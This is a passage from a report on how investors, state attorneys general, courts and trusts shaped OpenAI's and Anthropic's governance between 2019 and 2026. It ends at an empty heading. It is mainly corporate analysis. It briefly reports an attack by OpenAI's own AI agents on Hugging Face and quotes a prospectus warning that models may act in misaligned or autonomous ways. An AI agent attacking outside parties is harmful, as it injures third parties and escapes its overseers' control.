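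SoftBank's announcement confirms the statement about conditions. The statement about investors who declined is harder to check because the lawyers did not name them or give a number or amount. Apple had reportedly considered joining the 2024 round but did not, and ITPro gives no reason for its decision. Top executives left OpenAI just before the round closed, which could also have put some investors off.

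OpenAI had an obvious interest in making the claim. Bonta could have opposed the restructuring, and the lawyers were trying to persuade him that the mission would suffer without it. They warned that better-funded companies with no charitable purpose would overtake OpenAI. But misleading Bonta would have been a serious risk, because he oversees California's charities and OpenAI needed his cooperation. Some investors probably did decline for the reason given, but it is unclear whether there were enough of them to endanger OpenAI's funding.

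The demand for OpenAI's 2024 notes suggests that investors who refused to take part did not reduce the amount it raised in that round. Hu and Cai reported strong demand, and a source told the Financial Times that the round was so oversubscribed that OpenAI could ask investors to stay away from its competitors. The refusals might still have reduced the price by leaving fewer bidders.

A stronger reply on OpenAI's behalf is that investors in 2024 were buying a note that would turn into ordinary, uncapped shares if all went well, and could get their money back if it didn't. Their enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence of demand for capped stakes. A $6.6 billion round is also a poor guide to a $40 billion one. When SoftBank signed the larger deal, it was still in talks with the institutions it hoped would supply a quarter of the money.

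But this reply creates a problem for the letter, because if OpenAI's recent rounds already promised a way out of the old structure, that structure should have deterred fewer investors. Those who declined must have doubted that OpenAI could complete the change, or wanted ordinary shares immediately. Some may have thought the price too high and given the structure as a polite excuse.

In earlier deals, at lower valuations, the cap did not keep investors away. Microsoft invested $13 billion under caps. In January 2023, Fortune reported that venture firms were also buying employees' capped stakes, which could have returned up to $150 billion. The lawyers objected that the structure did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". This objection was to the kind of security on sale, which OpenAI could change without weakening the nonprofit's control, and it did so five months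 later.

### How far investors changed OpenAI

SoftBank's contract is the clearest evidence of investor influence over OpenAI in this period, because SoftBank published how much less it would pay if the profit rules stayed the same. The 2024 notes also support this conclusion, though their terms come from press reports and unnamed sources. Together, the two deals gave OpenAI a large financial reason to remove its profit cap by a fixed date.

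The funding conditions don't prove that OpenAI would have kept the cap without this pressure. The restructuring was already under way when the 2024 round closed, and Hu reported that it was expected to give Altman shares in the company. OpenAI had announced its plan to become a public benefit corporation three months before it signed with SoftBank. Managers who already wanted the change could accept such a condition with little to lose, then present it to regulators as a reason to approve the plan. The letter to Bonta presented the conditions this way.

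The contract conditions are good evidence of investor influence, but the only direct evidence that investors refused stakes with capped returns is OpenAI's own statement. OpenAI could have tested how much the cap mattered by offering capped stakes at a lower price in its 2024 round, but no public account describes such an offer.

None of the reported conditions required OpenAI to change its testing, safeguards or rules for releasing models. Investors obtained a larger claim on future profits, and the nonprofit lost its right to all profits above the caps. Shareholders and employees therefore had more to gain from very high profits, and so more to lose if OpenAI delayed a product for safety reasons, but under the contracts, the company still decided whether to delay.

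## Official agreements and court records on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and either could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's recapitalization. In October 2025 both agreed not to object, in exchange for about 20 commitments. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on returns, but the OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

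### The old structure, the first plan and the result

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit cap | Fixed multiple for each investor | Ordinary shares; cap not mentioned | No cap |
| Control of the board | Nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit | Nonprofit would hold shares but not control | Foundation appoints all directors and can remove them |
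| Directors' duties | Mission ahead of investors | Balance mission, stockholders and others affected | Mission only on safety and security; balance on everything else |
| Safety committee | Part of the nonprofit's board from 2024 | Not mentioned | Stays in the Foundation and can halt releases |
| Nonprofit's economic share | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About $30 billion in shares | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

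Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) makes this comparison at greater length and takes the 2% and $30 billion figures from press reports. Lawyers and former OpenAI employees organized the group to oppose the restructuring, but they judged the result much better than the plan, though still worse than the old structure.

### How the nonprofit kept control

Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have exchanged its control for shares and spent its money on health care, education and science. OpenAI explained that its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

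Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun her review that October, after news of the restructuring. Her office hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's investigation took about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

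On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI (2025) credited civic leaders and talks with the two attorneys general, and Jennings's office also says the change followed their prompting. OpenAI's managers may also have wanted to fend off a takeover bid by Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that the company was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly for that reason. But the attorneys general probably mattered more, since OpenAI needed them not to sue.

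The May announcement also confirmed the end of the profit cap. Sam Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate the development of advanced AI, but not now that there were many. He didn't mention that billions of dollars from investors were conditional on the change.

SoftBank, which had not yet paid most of the money it had promised, said after the announcement that nothing had really changed. This is consistent with its contract, which has no published condition on control of OpenAI. It could also mean that SoftBank never expected the nonprofit's control to harm its interests.

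### What the Foundation received for the cap

The Foundation gave up its right to all profit above the caps and received 26% of the company. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much profit OpenAI eventually makes. Under the payment order that Musk's lawyers described, the nonprofit would have received 2% of profits until outside investors had collected $261 billion, and everything after that. A simple comparison, which ignores later dilution and the warrant, looks like this:

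| Total profit paid out (illustration) | Nonprofit's share under the old order | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $4 billion | $52 billion |
| $353 billion | $92 billion | $92 billion |
| $1 trillion | $739 billion | $260 billion |

The new terms are better for the Foundation only if OpenAI pays out less than about $353 billion over its lifetime. Some of the old caps would have risen by 20% a year, and later investors would have had their own caps. Both would have delayed the nonprofit's large payments, which would have made the new terms look better. The Foundation's 26% stake also has a market price today. By December 2026 the Foundation had $167 billion and was the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

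The warrant is meant to restore some of what the Foundation lost in the futures where OpenAI is most profitable. OpenAI says the warrant will provide "significant additional equity" if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, but hasn't published the number of shares. A tenfold rise from a $500 billion valuation would make OpenAI worth at least $5 trillion, four times its valuation in the October 2026 funding round.

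Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when deciding whether a model is safe to release. The old structure had a similar problem, since the nonprofit would have owned nearly all profit above the caps. But the 15-year deadline is new, and a delay could now cost the Foundation money even if the company made the same profit later.

### Power over directors

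The detailed terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which a lawyer for OpenAI signed on the nonprofit's behalf. Delaware's published conditions are nearly the same. Both give the Foundation, through its Class N shares, the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI's PBC. Both also give it the power to remove directors, but neither describes that power as "sole".

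The omission matters because the PBC's charter lets stockholders remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the threshold counts all shares, and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other side needs about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. With the holdings of October 2025, that was impossible without Microsoft. Stockholders can therefore remove a director they consider too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

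The Foundation could weaken this protection by selling its ordinary shares. The commentary *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) points out that the Class N power does not depend on the 26% stake, so the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still appoint the board. But it would then have no ordinary votes to oppose a removal, which would need the support of only two-thirds of the shares held by others, instead of nine-tenths.

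Under the Class N terms, the PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create stock that votes in director elections, except for certain shares used in acquisitions. An investor in a future round therefore can't buy the right to elect a director unless the Foundation agrees.

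### Safety and security decisions

On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than an ordinary PBC's duty to balance the two. For example, directors deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release must ignore the revenue the company would lose by waiting, though they may consider revenue when setting prices or deciding how to lobby.

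Many decisions fall in between, such as how many computers to assign to safety research or how fast to train the next model. Neither the memorandum nor the charter defines "safety and security" precisely. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to publish the contract that sets out the Foundation's approval right, because outsiders can't otherwise tell which decisions the rule covers.

The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation's board. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information the PBC's directors regularly get.

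The committee is less separate from the company than this suggests. It had four members, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, and at the time of the restructuring Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The committee's other three members must therefore have sat on both. They had to ignore stockholders' interests when acting for the committee and weigh those interests in most of their other work.

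The PBC also had to adopt the OpenAI Charter as its guiding principles. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But Not For Private Gain notes that this commitment is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and argues that it cannot bind the company unless it is. The Foundation also lost the right to govern AGI technology, which Altman had told Congress in 2023 was reserved for the nonprofit.

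### Who can enforce the terms

California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, can use her powers over the state's charities. Both attorneys general can also act if the Foundation's directors breach their duty to the mission, for example by putting profit first and approving a release they know is dangerous.

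The attorneys general have less direct power over the PBC, because they supervise charities, not ordinary businesses. If the PBC ignored the safety committee, the Foundation would be the natural party to enforce its contract with the PBC or replace the directors. An attorney general would mainly have to show that the Foundation had failed to act. The memorandum gives the public and OpenAI's employees no right to sue.

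The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before agreeing to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

This provision requires notice but does not grant a veto. An attorney general who objected would have three weeks to prepare a case, and the Foundation would pay for experts. The list does not expressly include a change to the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety issues. A separate term requires advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority but does not specify how many days.

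The memorandum's largest gap is that it lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give up the Class N shares. The Foundation keeps its promised control and its protective provisions only while it holds those shares. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control, so California would receive notice. The directors would also need to explain how surrendering control served the mission, and an attorney general could challenge that explanation in court. But most of the directors making the decision would also be directors of the company being released from the Foundation's control.

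### The critics' case and the official reply

In April 2025, the open letter Not For Private Gain (2025) asked both attorneys general to block the original plan. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They also included Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose model of shareholder voting predicts "amoral drift", and Michael Dorff, who led the study of investment in PBCs.

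The letter argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because its purpose was to make sure AGI benefits humanity and money can't buy equivalent influence over a leading developer. It compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. This argument is much less persuasive if the nonprofit rarely used its control.

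The letter also pointed out that OpenAI had not explained why simplifying its shares required ending nonprofit control. The October restructuring supported this point, as it simplified the shares and left the nonprofit in control.

A second letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), called the May reversal a possible step in the right direction but asked for details, because a standard PBC under Delaware law would still have lacked most of the old safeguards. The October terms addressed some of these concerns. Page Hedley, one of the letter's organizers, named two "silver linings" in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases. But he thought having nearly identical boards badly undermined the Foundation's power to hire and fire directors.

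Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had dated the problem to at least November 2023, when the board briefly dismissed Altman. Altman's return partly supports Weissman, since the board could not keep him out. But the dismissal shows that directors with legal control will sometimes use it against the company's managers.

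The attorneys general replied that their terms put safety first and that they would enforce them. Jennings described a "long and intensive negotiation" and said her office was not shy about going to court. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI". Their strongest evidence is the difference between the December plan and the October result, because without their intervention the nonprofit would probably have become a wealthy minority stockholder. Their answer to Weissman is weaker, because they could define the Foundation's powers but couldn't make directors who also serve the company want to use them.

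### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit threatened to undo the restructuring. He wanted the court to award damages, break up the for-profit, and remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from their posts (Ruwitch, 2026).

The trial ended on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony. The nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for filing. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). DW reported that the verdict was unanimous, that the judge dismissed the claims, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not vindicate the recapitalization.

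The court records contain more detail about investors' demands than the verdict does. In a filing quoted in the April 2025 letter, OpenAI wrote that investors in its recent rounds had "insisted on conditions" that would apply if it failed to "simplify its capital structure". Some could withhold money they had promised, and others could take back their investment with interest. This is a first-hand account from the company that agreed to the conditions, and it matches SoftBank's contract and the reported terms of the 2024 notes.

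The filing describes a demand about shares and profits, and the quoted passage does not mention control of the board. OpenAI was still planning to end nonprofit control at the time, so if investors had also demanded that, it had a strong reason to say so. The earlier trial exhibits, such as Amy Hood's email about the cap and the messages about investors' loyalty, don't record such a demand either. But most date from before the 2024 round, so they can't show what its investors said in private.

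Kolter's testimony at the trial also bears on Weissman's criticism. He said the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. So there is now some evidence that the nonprofit has restrained the company, though Kolter's published remarks don't include how long the delays were or the reasons for them. Managers might not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has never asked for a major sacrifice.

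Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a different impression when he described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may have been loose wording. Still, "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

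### The independence of the Foundation's board

The agreements gave OpenAI one year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who sat only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met this requirement about seven weeks early, on September 9, 2026, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also joined the safety committee, and the Foundation says he attends PBC board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

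California's wording raises a small doubt about whether Christiano's appointment met the requirement. The memorandum says that one "current" director will serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI's account said that an existing director would "transition" to that role, but Christiano was new to the board. Delaware's version only requires two directors who are not on the PBC's board, which OpenAI plainly has. Even the critical website *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement, and Not For Private Gain had itself recommended a new director with relevant expertise.

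Christiano has been critical of OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment may improve the safety committee more than it changes the full board, where nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards, compared with seven of eight in October 2025.

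Two of the nine directors, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain pointed out that both run companies that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires most PBC directors to be independent but lets the PBC's board judge whether a relationship could compromise a director's independence.

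Some directors also have financial interests in OpenAI's suppliers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, evidence from the Musk case showed that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Taking away every investor's vote would not have prevented this kind of conflict.

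### Compliance and inquiries in 2026

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record on each of the 20 commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on another eight, often because nothing was public either way. It found possible breaches of three:

- the mission-only rule, because of security failures that included an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face
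- the duty to give the Foundation enough staff and resources
- the requirement for a mostly independent board

It rated OpenAI partially compliant on protecting teenagers and could not tell whether the required board committees existed. The last two commitments were not yet due. One was to appoint a second Foundation-only director, which OpenAI did soon afterwards. The other was to publish a report on the PBC's progress toward its mission, which the memorandum requires at least once a year and OpenAI had not done by then.

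Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the PBC, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. The memorandum requires the PBC to provide reasonable support free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two sides disagree. So if the safety committee lacks staff, the Foundation has probably not insisted on them.

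Critics disagree about whether OpenAI has changed its mission. *OpenAI Report Card* says the company removed references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain rated the commitment to keep the mission unchanged as met. The memorandum protects the mission as worded in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". That wording dates from at least 2020. OpenAI may have changed how it describes its mission elsewhere without breaching the agreement.

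Bracy, whose coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups had requested public records, wrote in July 2026 that the California attorney general's office had confirmed an open investigation into OpenAI. She did not give its subject, so it is unclear whether it concerns the memorandum. In September the office announced that it was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and in November the state sued OpenAI over it, according to the Los Angeles Times.

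*OpenAI Report Card* lists a House Oversight Committee investigation and an October demand from the Federal Trade Commission, also sent to Anthropic, for documents on safety incidents and consumer protection. Bracy's coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI fully disclose the Foundation's powers before it sells shares to the public. Investors would then know before buying that the Foundation can halt a profitable release, and those who object could stay away or offer a lower price.

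## Anthropic's charter and securities filings

The powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust come from the company's charter and a separate trust agreement, and stockholders have had ways to change both. Anthropic was never a charity, and no state official has an agreement with the Trust like the ones that let two state attorneys general go to court over the OpenAI Foundation's powers. The Trust's ability to resist investors or managers therefore depends largely on who can amend the charter and the trust agreement.

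### How the trustees gained a board majority

Anthropic planned from the start for outsiders to choose some of its directors. The investment documents for its 2021 Series A provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", according to the company's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The committee was not due to elect any directors until 2023, and Anthropic and its lawyers used the time to turn it into the Trust. The first investors accepted this plan when they bought their shares, which makes it a case of investor selection.

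When Anthropic created the Trust in May 2023, the board had five seats. The trustees would elect one director at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones (Morley and colleagues). The charter set the last step for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A commenter quoted that clause on the forum LessWrong, under a copy of the post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

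The fundraising milestone came first. The blog AI Lab Watch obtained the charter from the state of Delaware in 2024, and its post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* dates the last step to November of that year. The board must therefore have recorded the $6 billion in March. Anthropic's first four venture rounds had raised only about $1.9 billion, so most of the rest presumably came from Amazon and Google. Their money gave the trustees the right to a majority two and a half years early. In Aghion and Bolton's model, a founder who needs more money has to give investors more control. Anthropic's charter, written before the company needed the larger sums, instead gave the trustees more control once it had raised enough money.

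The trustees were slow to fill the seats. They planned to elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. They appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. By then the board had grown. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, listed its members on October 7, 2026, less than three weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus:

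| Elected by | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred stockholders (investors) | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

Because one seat was vacant, the Trust's directors held only three of the six filled seats, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. Nearly two years after the trustees gained the right to elect a majority, their directors could therefore still lose a vote to the other three. The right to elect directors protects the mission only when the trustees use it, and they could give their directors a majority by filling the vacant seat.

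The Trust has also had vacancies and high turnover. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Two of them, Jason Matheny of the research organization RAND and Paul Christiano, had left by April 2024, and the others did not replace them promptly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined, but he was not among the four trustees Lichtenberg listed in October. The four were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Shah is the only original trustee among them.

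Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Christiano, its best-known safety specialist, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trustees can ask Anthropic for information and resources, but the company may sometimes refuse, for example to protect customers' secrets. Trustees without a technical background may find it harder to know what to ask for.

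### Overriding the Trust before the listing

In 2023 Anthropic called the stockholders' power to override the trustees a "failsafe", but it did not say how large a supermajority they would need. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that stockholders could overrule the trustees or abolish the Trust. Without the thresholds, outsiders couldn't tell how easily stockholders could do either.

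The charter that AI Lab Watch obtained contained the thresholds. Stockholders could amend the Trust's rights by either of two votes, and both became harder to win in November 2025:

| Requirement | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A | Majority | 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
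| Or one combined vote of all voting stock | 75% | 85% |
| In either case, the board | 75% | 75% |

Shares without votes did not count, and neither did the Trust's own.

Outside investors could not have won the separate votes without the founders. The seven founders now own about the same number of shares each. If that was also true at the time of the votes, winning required the agreement of four founders until November 2025 and six after that.

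The Series A investors had a veto over this method too, and later rounds could not dilute it. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) estimates that about 48.6 million of the company's 1.12 billion shares were Series A. People who held just over 2% of the company could therefore block a change. Jaan Tallinn had led that round, so some of Anthropic's most mission-minded backers probably kept this veto long after their money had become a tiny part of the total invested.

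Investors were even further from winning a combined vote, which would have bypassed both vetoes. In Notice.co's count, investors held 32% of the shares, and some of those, including FTX's, had no votes. The other 68% was common stock, which at a company like this belongs mostly to founders and employees. If 108 million of the investors' 361 million shares lacked votes, common stockholders alone had 75% of the votes. The count is rough, but it suggests that Anthropic's founders and staff were much closer than its investors to being able to override the Trust in 2024.

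A change would also have needed the votes of 75% of the board, or four of its five directors. While the trustees had elected only Kreps, the other four directors could have approved a change without him. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to agree, and the trustees could replace directors they no longer trusted.

Another clause made the override harder to interpret. It seemed to prevent Anthropic from weakening the Trust while the Trust's share existed, and only the trustees could agree to convert that share. AI Lab Watch said this reading "seems crazy" and set it aside. However, loops read the September 2026 charter in much the same way and found no provision in it for stockholders to override the trustees. If that is right, the override could only be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

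AI Lab Watch's author had also worried about the trust agreement because it lets groups of stockholders enforce the Trust. An adviser said this was normal in Delaware and relevant only if the trustees broke the rules. The author also tentatively came to see the thresholds as reasonable. The criticism that the Trust was powerless against investors therefore looks too strong for 2024, though it was a fair inference from what Anthropic had published.

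### The five classes of stock

Anthropic replaced much of this arrangement when it went public. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic investors | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
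| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

In an ordinary stockholder vote, only Class A and Class F shares count. Suppose public investors propose that Anthropic spend less on safety testing. The founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly 1.7 billion together. That is probably about a fifth of all Class A shares, since Amazon's and Google's shares are Class N. If every other Class A holder votes for the proposal and the founders vote against it, the proposal gets about 40% of the total vote and fails.

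The founders' company needs a majority of its remaining members to decide how to vote its single share, which means four if all seven remain. If they can't reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes support a proposal, 60% of Class F votes do too, and it passes. A deadlock among the founders would therefore give public stockholders control of that decision.

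Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that issuing more Class A stock doesn't reduce the 50.1%. Selling or donating shares doesn't reduce it either. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion of their current $20 billion at the listing price. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote. The votes of some donated shares may also stay with management. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that two charities have given Amodei an irrevocable right to vote their stock.

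Class F ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain at their company, so five founders would have to leave. Class T has no expiry date.

The Trust's trustees choose four of the seven directors, and the founders elect the other three through the general vote. If every seat is filled, the trustees' directors can outvote the founders'.

Because the Trust can elect most directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) explains that this exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. Companies that qualify for the exemption usually have one dominant owner, but the Trust has no claim on Anthropic's profit.

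### Overriding the Trust after the listing

The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust after the listing, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. His short summary doesn't give the thresholds. Employees seem to take part through Class E, which Popular AI describes as a vote on specified protections. On this account, the founders alone cannot overrule the trustees, and neither can public investors, Amazon and Google combined.

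The possible coalitions are much narrower than in 2024, when early investors also had a veto over one of the two methods. If Mowshowitz is right, a group like Tallinn's can no longer stop the founders and employees from changing the Trust. Later investors have also lost any part they had in overriding it.

In October 2026, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its prospectus, answering one of the critics' main complaints, that the documents were not public. Lawyers and stockholders can now check the rules themselves, as AI Lab Watch had asked two years earlier.

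The critics were right that people outside the Trust could override it, but investors no longer look like the main danger. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) compares the company with OpenAI in November 2023 and asks who can say no when safety and commercial interests conflict. OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with the chief executive against the directors who had dismissed him. If trustees tried to remove Amodei, Anthropic's founders and employees might also side with him, and they would have a legal procedure for overriding the trustees.

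The employees' vote could also protect the Trust, because founders who wanted to abolish it for commercial reasons would have to persuade a staff that includes many people who care about AI safety. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so a rival cannot gain influence by hiring them. But most employees probably also own Class A shares or options, which rise in value with profit, so their vote is a better safeguard against a few reckless founders than against a decision that would make the whole staff richer.

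The trustees' ordinary power is indirect. According to the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. If Anthropic were about to release a model the trustees thought dangerous, they could advise the board and replace directors, but they could not stop the release. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release.

### What the prospectus told investors

American companies must warn buyers of what could go wrong before selling shares to the public. About 69,800 of the prospectus's 240,000 words are warnings, according to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. Some concern control, and others concern the technology:

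- Public stockholders will usually be unable to change the result of a vote, however they cast their own, a warning that Lichtenberg quotes.
- Anthropic's models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", which Rijo found among the 18 risks in the summary.
- "No single insurer" may be able to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, as Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reported.
- Anthropic's own public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation".

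An amendment on November 2 added a warning about the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published safety framework. The company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration in AI progress caused by AI itself. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, explains that this could trigger extra safety rules. Investors learned about two weeks before the sale that these rules might soon apply to Anthropic's most important work.

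Chakravorti, a business school dean, objects that the prospectus treats harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. He wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for people who aren't investors. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow. A prospectus is written for investors, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic ignores these harms. But as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a duty to consider the people it affects, and Chakravorti argues that its disclosures on this subject describe its efforts but not their results.

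Mowshowitz complains instead that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He says the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misaligned models as a fairly routine problem. As he reads it, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators in its offices even if other companies don't, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. In the prospectus, Anthropic presents AI that speeds up AI research as central to its business and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this.

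This would reassure an investor who feared that the trustees would stop the company from competing. The prospectus mentions the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests, but a general duty is easier to accept than a forecast of how many billions a six-month delay would cost. The warning may still matter legally, since investors who bought after reading it will find it harder to complain that Anthropic misled them about its priorities.

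Figures are available for two costs of Anthropic's wider public purpose. In the third quarter of 2026, a program that matches employees' donations to charity added $2.0 billion in non-cash charges. Without them, the company's operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price, into its Public Benefit Fund, so other stockholders own a smaller part of the company.

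Investors accepted both the donation matching and the gift of shares, so they will evidently tolerate some forgone profit when they know about it in advance. But neither is a good guide to what a safety restriction would cost. Donation matching also helps Anthropic recruit, and a gift of shares has a definite size, whereas the cost of withholding a model depends on a future decision by the directors and could range from nothing to more than the whole fund.

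### How analysts judged the structure

Before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) rated several aspects of the company for investors. PitchBook gave governance 8.0 and expected the filing to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range of any category. One open question was whether the Amodeis would have founder control. The score could fall by 2.5 points but rise by only 0.5, which suggests that PitchBook thought an unwelcome governance surprise could matter a good deal.

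The prospectus then gave the founders a majority of the general vote, but demand was still strong enough for Anthropic to price the shares above its expected range. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the investment bank Needham began covering the stock on its first day of trading, with a buy recommendation and a price target of $150. That was 81% above the offer price. Needham was not among the 22 banks on the cover of the October prospectus, so it had a less obvious reason than those banks to promote the sale.

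Analysts' price targets are often optimistic, and neither this one nor the listing price separates the value of the business from any discount for its governance. Some investors may even have liked founder control because it limits what the trustees can do.

### How power shifted from 2021 to 2026

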